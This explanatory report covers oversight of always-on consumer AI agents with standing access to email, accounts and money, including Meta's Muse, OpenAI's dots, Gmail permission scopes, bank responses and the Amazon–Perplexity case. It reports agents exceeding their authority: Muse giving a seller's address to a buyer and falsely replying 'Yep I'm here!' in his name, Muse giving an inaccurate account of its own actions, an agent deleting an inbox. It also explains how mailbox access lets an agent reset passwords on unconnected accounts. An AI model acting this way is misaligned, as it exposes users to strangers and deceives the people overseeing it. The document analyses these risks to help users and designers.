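# Oversight of always-on AI agents that hold standing access to a consumer's email, accounts and money

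## What always-on consumer agents are and how they get access

An always-on agent is an AI system that keeps working on a person's tasks in the background, without a new prompt for each step. The user links it to an email account, a calendar, some shops or a payment card, and tells it in a sentence or two what to do. The agent may then read mail, fill in forms, write to strangers and buy things for days or weeks while the user does other things. A company that runs such software has administrators and security staff to monitor it. Oversight of consumer agents has to work for a person who has only a phone and the settings the maker provides.

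### The main products

OpenClaw, an open-source program that appeared in late 2025, made always-on agents popular among hobbyists. It runs on a computer the user owns and can access whatever the user connects to it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported meetups of enthusiasts and a good deal of nervousness. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, said that OpenClaw's set-up meant it "shouldn't feel safe for most people".

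The large companies followed with versions that need no technical skill. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with a browser. People talk to it in an app or in WhatsApp, choose which of their apps it may use, and can let it pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026). That was a Tuesday, which matches the announcement day in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. An Associated Press story, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), puts the launch in August, apparently by mistake.

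OpenAI launched agents called dots inside ChatGPT on 29 September. Each dot has a cloud computer, which its user can open at any time to watch the work. Riley counted more than 4,000 apps that dots can reach through OpenAI's plugins, and with permission a dot can also work on the user's laptop. At first, individual users needed the $100-a-month Pro plan. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended dots on 2 December to the $20 Plus plan and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Google has a rival agent, Gemini Spark, and Anthropic released Claude Duet as a research preview on 21 October, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

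The best usage figures are for Muse, though they should be read with care. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported from internal data that, around the start of October, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Hutchinson (2026) covered the 3 million figure on 1 October in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*. Three weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to Veiga. Some of this use is due to heavy advertising. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cited estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that 39% of Meta's advertising spending in the first weeks of October went to Muse, and that seven-day retention among US users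 was 30%.

So most people who try Muse seem to stop using it within a week. The account total is therefore a poor guide to how many agents are active, but it may be a fair guide to how many still have access, since a person who connects a mailbox on the first afternoon and then loses interest may well leave it connected.

### How the loop works

A chatbot answers and then waits, while an agent runs the same kind of large language model, which produces text in response to text, in a loop, as Sataua (2026) explained in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*. Ordinary software sends the model the user's instruction, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools, all as text. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a short structured request such as "search the mailbox for unpaid bills". The software carries out the request, adds the result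 to the record and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model makes no more tool calls or reaches an action that needs the user's agreement.

Besides tools, which let the model do things, an agent that works for weeks needs a memory. The model keeps nothing between runs, so the software saves notes and feeds the relevant ones back in. Meta's example is an agent that remembers friends' dietary restrictions when it sends out dinner invitations. The agent also needs something to start it when the user is absent, which can be a clock or an event. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that begin whenever a new Gmail message arrives. The agent also needs connectors, the links through which it uses other services.

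Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman in February 2026 that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over twenty of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all twenty right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Models have improved a good deal since February, but an agent that sorts fifty messages a day for two weeks makes 700 decisions, and at 99.9% accuracy it has about a 50% chance of getting at least one wrong.

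### From a sentence to a change in the mailbox

Before an agent can act on an instruction such as "keep my inbox tidy", it needs access to the user's mailbox. In ChatGPT, the user opens the settings, picks the mail app, signs in to the account and reviews the permissions that the connection requires. Such connections usually use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act inside another service without learning the user's password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists OAuth among the foundations of the company's connectors. The mail provider shows a consent page and, if the user agrees, issues an access token, a digital key that the agent's software presents with every request. Each token has a scope, the set of operations it allows, which might include only reading mail or also moving, deleting or sending messages.

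Access tokens often expire within hours, but the provider usually also issues a longer-lived token that the agent can use to get new ones without asking the user again. One click on a consent page can therefore give an agent access to a mailbox for months.

Some connections don't use this system. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can now sign in to websites with logins from a password manager. Muse can use passwords from a secure store, which Meta says keeps them hidden from the agent. A password has no scope, so an agent that signs in with one can generally do whatever the user can do on that site, unless the agent's own software sets a limit.

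Once the mailbox is connected, the user types the sentence and the software saves it. The next morning, a shop's sale announcement arrives and triggers a run. The software gives the model the saved sentence, any notes about this user's habits, the text of the announcement and the list of mail tools, and the model returns a call to archive the message. The software checks whether archiving needs the user's approval. If not, it sends the request to the mail provider with the token attached. The provider confirms that the token's scope covers archiving, moves the message out of the inbox and reports success. The model reads the report and finds nothing else to do, so the run ends, possibly before the user is awake.

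OpenAI tells administrators that the provider's approval, the OAuth scopes and ChatGPT's own action settings are "separate checks". All three determine whether the agent may archive messages, but not whether a particular message is clutter. That depends only on how the model interprets the user's request to "tidy" the inbox, so the agent could archive the announcement of a sale the user has been waiting a month for.

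### Permission that lasts

A one-time permission covers a single action. A standing permission is authority that the user grants once and the agent uses repeatedly, until it expires or the user withdraws it. ChatGPT puts the choice on the approval card that appears before an action: "Allow once" approves the action in hand, while "Always allow", which OpenAI offers only on some personal connections, lets later actions through without a prompt. Users can also set a general rule. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

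- "Always ask" requires approval even for reading.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but ask before it changes anything.
- "Allow low-risk actions" adds automatic approval for minor changes.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for every supported action, and OpenAI attaches a warning of elevated risk to it.

Meta told Axios that users can also limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time.

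These settings are easily misread because they control when ChatGPT asks before acting but don't change the token. The user has in effect granted two standing permissions, one to access the mailbox and another to use that access without asking. The second is more visible and easier to change. A worried user who switches from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask" withdraws only the second permission, and ChatGPT keeps the same access to the mailbox until the user disconnects the account.

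OpenAI does not allow standing permission for some actions. For example, certain plugins let a user trade assets from within ChatGPT, and each transaction needs explicit confirmation, whatever permissions the user has saved for the app. Standing permission calls for caution because someone who grants it in October is agreeing to things the agent will do in December, about messages nobody has written yet.

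Some agents can only read what they are connected to, while others can also act on it. Meta lets people decide whether Muse only reads their mail or can also send it. OpenAI makes a dot's connections read-only when the dot has no assigned task and is looking for ways to help, so it cannot send or change anything. Read-only access is more limited because it leaves the mailbox unchanged, but it still carries risks. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text in an email or web page that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to handing someone "your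 keys and a to-do list", with the risk depending on which keys.

### Why people want them, and why they cannot watch them

Despite his doubts about OpenClaw, Greenstein once had an agent get his clothes to the dry cleaner. The agent emailed the cleaner, arranged a pickup time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when it was done. An early tester of dots had forgotten to bill a publication for his work. His agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Ortiz, who calls herself one of the biggest sceptics of such agents, set up a dot on a whim and said the things it flagged unprompted "honestly amazed" her. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is advertising, but it gives similar everyday examples, such as spotting that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and preparing a refund request.

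These are anecdotes, mostly from enthusiasts and people in the industry, and they don't show how often agents fail at the same chores. They do show that an agent is useful for things its user isn't thinking about, such as the tester's forgotten invoice.

Constant supervision would remove that value. If Greenstein had approved every email to the cleaner and every look through the doorbell camera, he could as easily have made the arrangements himself. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that some people "micromanage every output and wonder why AI feels like more work". Others half-supervise their agents at all hours. Goldman cites an investor's story of a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents. More approval prompts do not reliably make agents safer either. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start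 approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them.

### The oversight gap

If users cannot watch everything an agent does, they need a way to tell where watching matters. An oversight gap is a point where the agent can act beyond what the user would have approved and the user cannot see or stop it in time. Finding one means comparing four things. The inbox example can illustrate them, using an invented but ordinary Thursday.

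| | In the inbox example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| What the user meant | Clear away advertising and keep anything from the school or the bank | The user's head, and partly the words "keep my inbox tidy" |
| What the permission allows | Reading, archiving and deleting any message | The token's scope and the app's settings |
| What the agent does | Archives 40 advertisements and a school newsletter with a form due on Friday | The mailbox |
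| What the user sees | A notification that the agent archived 41 messages | The phone |

The permission here is far wider than the user's intention, as it nearly always is, because mail providers do not offer a scope for "advertising but not the school". The gap comes from the combination of wide permission, silent action and a deadline. If the agent had been required to stop before archiving anything from the school, the user would have caught the mistake. If all 41 messages had been advertisements, the silence would not have mattered. A user who opens the archive on Thursday evening can still sign the form. By Monday the mistake is just as visible and just as easy to reverse in the mailbox, but the child can no longer go on the school trip.

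A user may be unable to see what an agent is doing, or unable to stop it easily. A man selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace didn't learn that Muse had given out his address until the buyer had turned up at his house. A Meta researcher knew that her OpenClaw agent was deleting her inbox, but had to run to the computer to halt it. OpenAI's latest app has an activity view in which users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's background work, and Muse keeps a list of what it has done and what it plans to do. Both help a user who thinks to look. They narrow the gap between the last two rows of the table but don't help with the first, because the software's only record of what the user meant is the instruction and whatever it has picked up about the user's habits.

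## Turning a vague request into an instruction the agent can follow

A person who asks an agent to "sort out my subscriptions" has left most of the job undecided. They haven't said which subscriptions count (only streaming services, or also the gym and the phone insurance?) or whether the agent may list, downgrade or cancel them. They haven't set limits, such as the largest cancellation fee they would pay, or said whom the agent may write to and what it may tell them. The agent also doesn't know whether the job ends this afternoon or runs for years, or how to handle awkward cases, such as a music service that the user never opens but a daughter plays every day.

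A human assistant would fill the gaps in a vague request using common sense and some knowledge of the user's family. Language models also fill gaps, often sensibly, which is why short requests work as well as they do. But the user doesn't see this happen, and learns how the model interpreted the request only from the results.

### Why a standing request is riskier than a single one

An agent that misreads a standing request applies that misreading to everything that arrives, whereas misreading a one-time request produces one mistake, usually while the user still remembers asking.

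Suppose an agent handles 100 similar messages and makes two mistakes on average. The mistakes might be independent slips, with a 2% chance of error on each message. Or they might come from misreading the instruction, with a 2% chance that the agent gets all 100 wrong and a 98% chance that it gets them all right. These two problems call for different kinds of checking. A user who checks three messages has only about a 6% chance of catching an independent slip (1 − 0.98^3), but would catch a misreading if there was one. It is therefore worth looking closely at the first few things an agent does under a new standing request, provided they include the kind of message the misreading affects.

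An instruction can also go out of date when the user's circumstances change, for example if they sell the item to a neighbour, go away for the weekend or move house.

### The keyboard sale

The best-documented example is Matt Robb's sale of an MX Keys Mini keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, told Sataua that he tried Muse "like a guinea pig". According to TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'*, he meant it to manage his listings for one day. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026) recounts that he entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. The app offered "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and he chose "Allow Always".

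On a Saturday, a buyer named Usman asked whether Robb's keyboard was still available, and Meta's AI agent, Muse, immediately said yes. Usman and Muse agreed on a price, which Robb later called a lowball, and Muse sent him Robb's home address. Several hours later, Usman arrived at the building with his wife and daughter. He had thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, because nothing identified the messages as Muse's. The Guardian interviewed both men and published its report on 28 September, which Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises.

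*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) takes its times from screenshots Robb posted of what Muse told him afterwards. The buyer reached the building at around 9:15 pm and messaged several times. At 9:27 he received the reply "Yep I'm here!", though Robb was out. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account, saying he had "got tied up", and offered to arrange another day. Muse told Robb about all of this late that night. Robb first wrote to Usman himself a day later.

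Robb then told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. He also told it to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test whether it would obey. He told the Guardian that it gave his address to five people.

The dates don't quite match. Muse's account puts the set-up on Thursday, 24 September, but according to Sataua, Robb got the bad news within a day of starting. If Muse's date is right, the single day Robb had in mind had ended before the buyer wrote. "Allow Always" had no end date, so the permission would have continued after that day.

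### What "Allow Always" allowed

Robb thought he had approved answers to enquiries. He wrote on Threads that he chose "Allow Always" because he was "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line". This was reasonable, because Facebook had introduced AI replies to buyers' messages in March, as Gülen (2026) reported in *Facebook adds Meta AI auto-replies to Marketplace messages*, and a seller could easily take "automatic replies" to mean replies of that kind.

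Meta's first public response came from David Singleton, whom SiliconANGLE identifies as vice president of engineering for consumer products at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. He offered to investigate and said that in similar past reports "Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer turned up. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, was right to leave the matter open at that stage, because the screenshots showed what Muse had done but not whether it had exceeded its permission.

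On 20 October, EconoTimes reported in *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* that Robb had since reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta intended to make the permission prompt clearer.

Muse had given Robb a different explanation. It wrote that he had supplied a pickup location and separately approved automatic replies, and that it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to put the address in replies to buyers. It added, "I never asked for consent."

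According to Meta, the permission included the address from the start, and the software worked as designed. In Muse's explanation, the model wrongly inferred that the permission included the address. A clearer prompt would fix the problem Meta describes, but it might do little about a fault in how the model reasons about authority.

Meta's account is the more likely of the two, even though Muse's reads like a confession. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is text generated after the fact, and it can be wrong. In another dispute that month, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., reported that Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta denied. The developer Manton Reece tried to reproduce the breach with his own code and found that the Mac's operating system blocked it. Reece (2026) concluded in *Muse privacy and trust* that Meta was probably right and that Muse had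 clearly made up its first explanation to Aten. The template would also help to explain the five friends. If the address was in a saved reply, an instruction typed into the chat may not have removed it. This is a guess, but it fits the reports better than the idea that the model apologised for a mistake and then repeated it five times.

Singleton is therefore probably right that no control was breached, but that doesn't answer Robb's complaint, which was about what the control permitted. SiliconANGLE also describes a component called the Sentinel, which checks everything Muse sends externally and which the agent cannot override. If the standing permission covered the address, there was no reason for the Sentinel to stop the message.

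### Three faults in one sale

Robb gave Muse his address so that it could set up the sale, and Muse used it to answer a stranger. The two purposes are closely related, since the buyer eventually needs to know the pickup location. But Robb hadn't decided who would get the address or when. Many sellers withhold it until they have agreed on a price, chosen a time and looked at the buyer's profile. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* distinguishes having information from deciding when to disclose it. Software loses that distinction when it stores the address as a form field without recording when it may be shared.

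Robb approved a channel for marketplace replies, and Muse treated this as approval of every message sent through it. A reply can confirm that a keyboard is in stock, commit the seller to a price, or invite someone to his home. "Marketplace replies" makes these sound like one kind of action because the software handles them all the same way, by sending text to a buyer. Meta separates access from approval when the user is buying. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that every purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. A user who buys a keyboard through Muse therefore gets a final check that Robb, who was selling one, did not.

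"Allow One Time" and "Allow Always" differ in how long a permission lasts, but neither specifies what it covers. A seller who wanted help with the tedious questions had to choose between approving each reply, which saves little work, and approving all of them. Meta had told Axios that users could limit Muse by task or period, but neither option Robb describes included such a limit.

OpenAI's approval cards are slightly better because they may offer "Allow low-risk actions" as an option between "Allow once" and "Always allow". OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message and sharing sensitive personal information, and a reply containing a home address does both. But the user has to trust OpenAI's idea of low risk, and "Always allow" gives no more detail about what it covers than Meta's version does.

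A better label would probably have saved Robb the trouble. It's hard to imagine him pressing a button that read "Send replies, accept offers and give out your address without asking". A better label wouldn't have fixed "Yep I'm here!", which was false whatever Robb had authorised. And if he had been at home and the sale had gone smoothly, he might still have felt delegation regret, a user's regret that the agent acted without authority even though it did the task well.

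### Do agents ask when a request is unclear?

Researchers have tested this mostly by giving a model part of a task and making the rest available from a simulated user, a second model given the full task. Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. Across six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once. The models often filled in missing details with guesses, produced a finished answer too soon, and then relied on it even after the user had supplied the facts.

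*UserBench* (2025), by Qian and colleagues, tests tasks closer to a consumer's errands. Its simulated users want to plan travel, but they start with vague goals and reveal their preferences gradually, so an agent has to draw those preferences out. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only 20% of the time. Even the best models uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking.

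The most encouraging result comes from programming. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from real bug reports and compared agents that could question a simulated user with agents that could not. Asking questions improved performance by up to 74%, but the models had trouble telling incomplete reports from complete ones, so they weren't good at judging when to ask.

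These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the percentages are probably out of date. The simulated users were also unusually patient, and a wrong guess led only to a poor answer. None of the three studies measured whether an agent takes an action its user never authorised, which matters most when the agent controls a real account. The studies are still relevant to how people should write instructions, because an agent can use a user's answer well once it has one but may not notice that it needs to ask. "Ask me if you're unsure" is therefore a weak safeguard on its own. Muse, for example, had the address and a standing approval, so it may not have been unsure about anything.

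### Rewriting "handle my Marketplace messages"

Buyers tend to ask the same things. In *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, Kinchlow (2026) lists three questions from his own experience as a seller: whether the item is still available, what the lowest acceptable price is, and whether the seller can hold it. A serious buyer will also ask where to collect it. The table applies five plausible readings of the request to three of these questions.

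| What "handle" might mean | "Is this still available?" | "What's the lowest you'll take?" | "Where do I pick it up?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write drafts for the user to send | Drafts "yes" | Drafts a reply | Drafts a reply |
| Answer simple questions and pass on the rest | Answers "yes" | Passes it on | Passes it on |
| Bargain, then bring the user the best offer | Answers "yes" | Names a price, agrees to nothing | Passes it on |
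| Bargain and accept an offer | Answers "yes" | Names a price and may close the deal | Passes it on |
| Complete the whole sale | Answers "yes" | Names a price and may close the deal | Sends the address and arranges a time |

Robb seems to have meant the third reading, since he expected to approve offers. He got the fifth.

The first column is nearly the same for every reading. A seller who checks an agent's first few replies will mostly see it telling people that the keyboard is available, and will learn almost nothing about which reading it is using. The replies differ only when someone asks about price or pickup, which may be days later and late in the evening. A cautious seller can find out sooner by having a friend pose as a buyer and ask about both. Robb's friends ran a similar test, but only after the damage was done.

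Here is one way to rewrite the request, for an invented listing at $100:

> Answer messages about my keyboard listing and no other listing. You may tell people whether it is available, describe it using what the listing says, and discuss the price. Never offer or agree to less than $80, and never reveal that figure. Don't accept any offer. Send me the best one and wait for my answer. Don't give anyone my address, phone number or schedule, don't say where I am, and don't arrange a pickup. Stop at 6 pm on Sunday, or when I tell you the keyboard is sold. If a buyer asks for anything else, tell them you need to check, then ask me.

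The first sentence identifies the item the rules apply to. Without it, the agent might apply them to a sofa that Robb's partner has listed from the same account. The second sentence lists the allowed actions, so the agent must ask before doing anything else. It also requires descriptions to match the listing, because an agent trying to make a sale might otherwise promise a buyer that the battery is new.

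The agent needs a separate instruction to keep the price floor secret. If a buyer asks for the lowest price, an agent told only to be helpful and truthful may reveal the floor. Many people would write "don't go below $80" and believe they had kept the final decision, but an agent could fairly read that as permission to accept $81. The floor is not itself permission to sell, so the instruction covers accepting offers separately.

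The line about private data would have forbidden both the message with the address and "Yep I'm here!". It bans the disclosure outright, so the agent doesn't have to judge whether a buyer is trustworthy. Arntz suggests using a public meeting place, which is safer. If Robb had entered a café as the pickup location, the worst outcome would have been a wasted trip for Usman. Arntz also warns that "Anyone who messages me" is a very different audience from "people I approve", and on Marketplace anyone can be a buyer.

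The expiry limits an otherwise open-ended permission to a weekend. It should be a date and time, because "until it sells" leaves the agent running if the seller gives the keyboard away and doesn't say so.

The rule for when the agent is unsure comes last because it covers only requests that the rest of the instruction doesn't address, such as "Can you hold it for me?" Holding an item for an hour is harmless, but holding it for a week may lose the sale, and the agent can't know how long the seller would accept. The instruction already bans the serious mistakes explicitly, so preventing them doesn't depend on the agent noticing that it is unsure.

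These instructions work only if the model follows them. If a user writes them and then presses "Allow Always", the software may permit everything they forbid, so it's worth choosing the narrower approval option as well.

### Will anyone write this?

The obvious objection is that nobody will write instructions this detailed. The rewritten instruction takes more than a hundred words to cover the sale of one second-hand keyboard, and a seller could answer several buyers in the time it takes to write. Robb tests technology for a living and didn't write one. People hand chores to an agent because they don't want to think about them, but writing the instruction requires more detailed thought than doing the chore themselves. It also requires foresight, since few people would think to forbid an agent from announcing that they are at home until they had heard of one doing it.

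The objection is right about most users and most tasks. A short sentence is fine for a single request with a harmless outcome. A careful brief makes more sense for a standing request that could cost money, reveal something private or bring a stranger to the door, and a frequent seller could reuse the same text with a new item, price and date. But a safeguard that depends on every user writing one will protect very few of them.

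The agent could write the instruction instead of the user. Before starting, it would state what it understands the request to allow, and the user would correct it. People find it much easier to spot a wrong rule than to come up with the right one. If Muse had sent Robb a message like "I'll reply to every buyer, accept offers I think are fair and send your address to anyone who agrees a price, until you turn this off", he could have objected on the Thursday.

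A restatement is useful only if it describes consequences. "I'll take care of your Marketplace messages" repeats the user's words and leaves all five readings open. The restatement also has to match what the software will do. A model could tell the user it will check before sharing the address while a saved template keeps sending it. It is safer for the software to build the summary from the stored permissions and templates, and for the model only to put it into plain language. A long summary would fail because users would tap "OK" without reading it.

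Short questions avoid some of that. Three questions distinguish most of the readings in the table: "May I accept an offer, or should I bring it to you?", "What is the lowest price I may discuss?" and "May I give buyers your address?" An agent could ask them at set-up in under a minute. If the user skips one, the agent could take the narrower reading of the request on that point.

The agent should ask the user a question when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that its reading of the request is wrong, L is the harm if it acts on that wrong reading, and c is the burden of interrupting the user. If a misreading would waste an hour and a question takes a minute, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 in 60. If a standing request would repeat the same mistake on twenty messages, the threshold drops to 1 in 1,200, because one answer settles all twenty. These numbers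 are illustrative, and an agent's estimate of p may be poor, as the programming experiment suggests. This is a reason to make the questions about price, address and acceptance a fixed part of setting up a sale, so that the agent asks them even when its estimate of p is low.

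## Limiting which accounts and data the agent can reach

The instructions for the keyboard sale included a rule against giving anyone the seller's address. A seller who never enters the address doesn't need that rule, because the agent can't share what it doesn't have. The rule is an instructed rule, a limit stated in words, and it works only while the model retains and follows it. A limit on access is an enforced rule, which software outside the model applies and the model can't override, however badly it misreads the request.

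The usual guide for setting such limits is least privilege, the computer security principle that a program should have only the access it needs to do its job. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) pair it with the rule that software should check that every access is authorized, and concede that both are hard to apply to an inbox. In their example, the agent receives an emailed request to forward the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger.

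Least privilege is hard to apply to an always-on agent told to look for ways to help, because the agent has no fixed job from which to work out the smallest sufficient set of permissions. Wu, Yang and colleagues note in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that developers therefore often give agents unrestricted access, since an agent can use only the tools and data it knows about. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that the more an agent needs to know about its user, the more private data it exposes. Least privilege therefore works best for tasks the user can specify.

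### What a mailbox permission allows

Google divides access to Gmail into scopes, and a program that wants to connect must ask for one or more of them. These are the main ones:

| Gmail scope | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Creating, renaming and deleting labels | Putting a label on a message |
| Metadata | Seeing senders, subject lines, dates and labels | Message text, attachments and keyword search |
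| Read-only | Reading and searching every message and attachment | Changing or sending anything |
| Send | Sending messages as the user | Reading anything |
| Compose | Writing drafts and sending messages | Reading the rest of the mailbox |
| Modify | Reading, labelling, archiving, sending, and moving messages to the bin | Permanent deletion |
| Full access | Everything above, and permanent deletion | Nothing in the mailbox |

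None of these scopes can limit an agent to a particular sender, label or range of dates. An agent that needs last month's electricity bill gets access to every message since the user opened the account. If 400 of the 20,000 messages in a mailbox are receipts, an agent that uses the read-only scope to find receipts can read fifty times as many messages as it needs.

Some Gmail scopes combine permissions in surprising ways. No scope covers drafts alone, so an agent that only writes drafts for its user to check also has permission to send them. Applying a label to a message requires the modify scope, which also permits sending, so a user who only wants receipts labelled must let the agent send email from their account.

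Google puts the read-only scope in its most tightly controlled category and the send scope one category lower. This makes sense if the danger is a dishonest developer collecting people's mail, but when an agent misreads its instructions, sending can easily do more harm than reading. Robb's trouble, for example, began with a message that Muse sent.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that broad permission levels such as read, write and admin poorly describe what agents' tools do. Three people labelled 120 tools by their consequences, such as reading, sending, deleting or spending, and Yan tested several ways of predicting those labels automatically. Assigning each tool a permission level gave exactly the right set of labels for 16.7% of the tools, compared with 72.5% for a language model that read the tools' descriptions.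 The levels got the main action right for 75.8% of the tools but missed much of what else the tools could do. Yan chose many of the tools because they were ambiguous or risky, so the levels would probably do better on an ordinary selection.

### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Most online services treat access to a person's mailbox as proof of identity. When a customer forgets a password, the service emails a link, and whoever opens it can choose a new password. An agent with read-only access to the mailbox can read that email. If it also has a browser, as Muse and dots do, it can request a reset, follow the link and log in to an account that its user never connected.

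Read-only access stops an agent from changing the mailbox, but it doesn't protect other accounts that send password reset links and login codes there. Even the metadata scope doesn't fully protect them, because some services put login codes in the subject line. A model with no malicious intent might still reset a password if it got stuck at a login page halfway through a chore.

A second factor that doesn't arrive by email, such as a passkey or a code from an authenticator app, blocks this route on sites that still ask for it after a reset. The user can also change the recovery address for the bank, the main shops and the mailbox to a second mailbox that no agent can open. Few people will do this for every account, but doing it for the five or six that hold money or a saved card removes most of the danger.

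### Tokens and passwords

When an agent connects with an access token, the service can identify which program is calling and can cancel the token without affecting the user's own login. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, cite OAuth as evidence that people can hand over limited authority and take it back.

A password doesn't limit which parts of an account the agent can use, and the service can't easily tell the agent from the customer. If the customer uses the same password elsewhere, it may also open those accounts. Storing the password where the model can't read it, as Meta says Muse does, stops the agent from revealing it, but the agent still has full access to the account once the software has entered the password.

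American banks are already dealing with agents that log in this way. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 22 October that major banks had detected outside agents operating inside customers' accounts without the banks' authorisation. Customers had generally given the agents their login details and permission to use them. Most banks forbid this by requiring customers to log in themselves. Mills's sources said some agents had contacted call centres and some had attempted actions that seemed independent of the customer's instructions.

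According to the same sources, Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Banks are also rewriting their terms of service and planning how to secure accounts, or restore customers' access to them, after a serious incident. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers shouldn't give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Most banks allow read-only access, which budgeting programs such as Quicken already have, or are moving towards it.

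Mills relied largely on unnamed people and gave no count of agents or sum of money lost. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but that doesn't contradict the report, since an agent that logs in with a customer's permission isn't rogue. The evidence that customers share passwords with agents, and that banks struggle to detect it, is much stronger than the evidence that agents acted independently. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so an agent that seemed to a bank to be acting independently may have been following a customer's odd request.

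Banks built their fraud checks for people, not for software that has a customer's own credentials, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The article describes an alternative at the brokerage Robinhood, which offers separate accounts for agents. An agent in such an account can't reach the customer's other funds, whatever it does with the login, though the customer bears the risk.

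### Whether the service has to agree

The banks argue that a customer's permission isn't enough and that the bank must also consent. Amazon took the same view when it sued Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user, and Amazon accused it of secretly entering customers' accounts and placing orders. A federal court in California barred the assistant from Amazon in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

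The Chinese news report *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑* (杨, 2026) explains that the court based its ruling on where the software runs. Comet's assistant runs in the browser on the user's own computer. It takes screenshots and sends them with the user's instruction to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions for what to do next. Since Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the court held that the user was the one accessing Amazon. It therefore found Amazon unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had broken US computer-hacking law. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

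Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

When Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary ban while the case continued. Its ruling was about hacking law and doesn't oblige a shop or a bank to let an agent in. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar agent traffic. The court's reasoning may not cover the most popular always-on agents either. Muse and dots work from cloud computers that Meta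 and OpenAI run, so those companies' machines do contact the shop, and a court applying the same test could reach the opposite answer.

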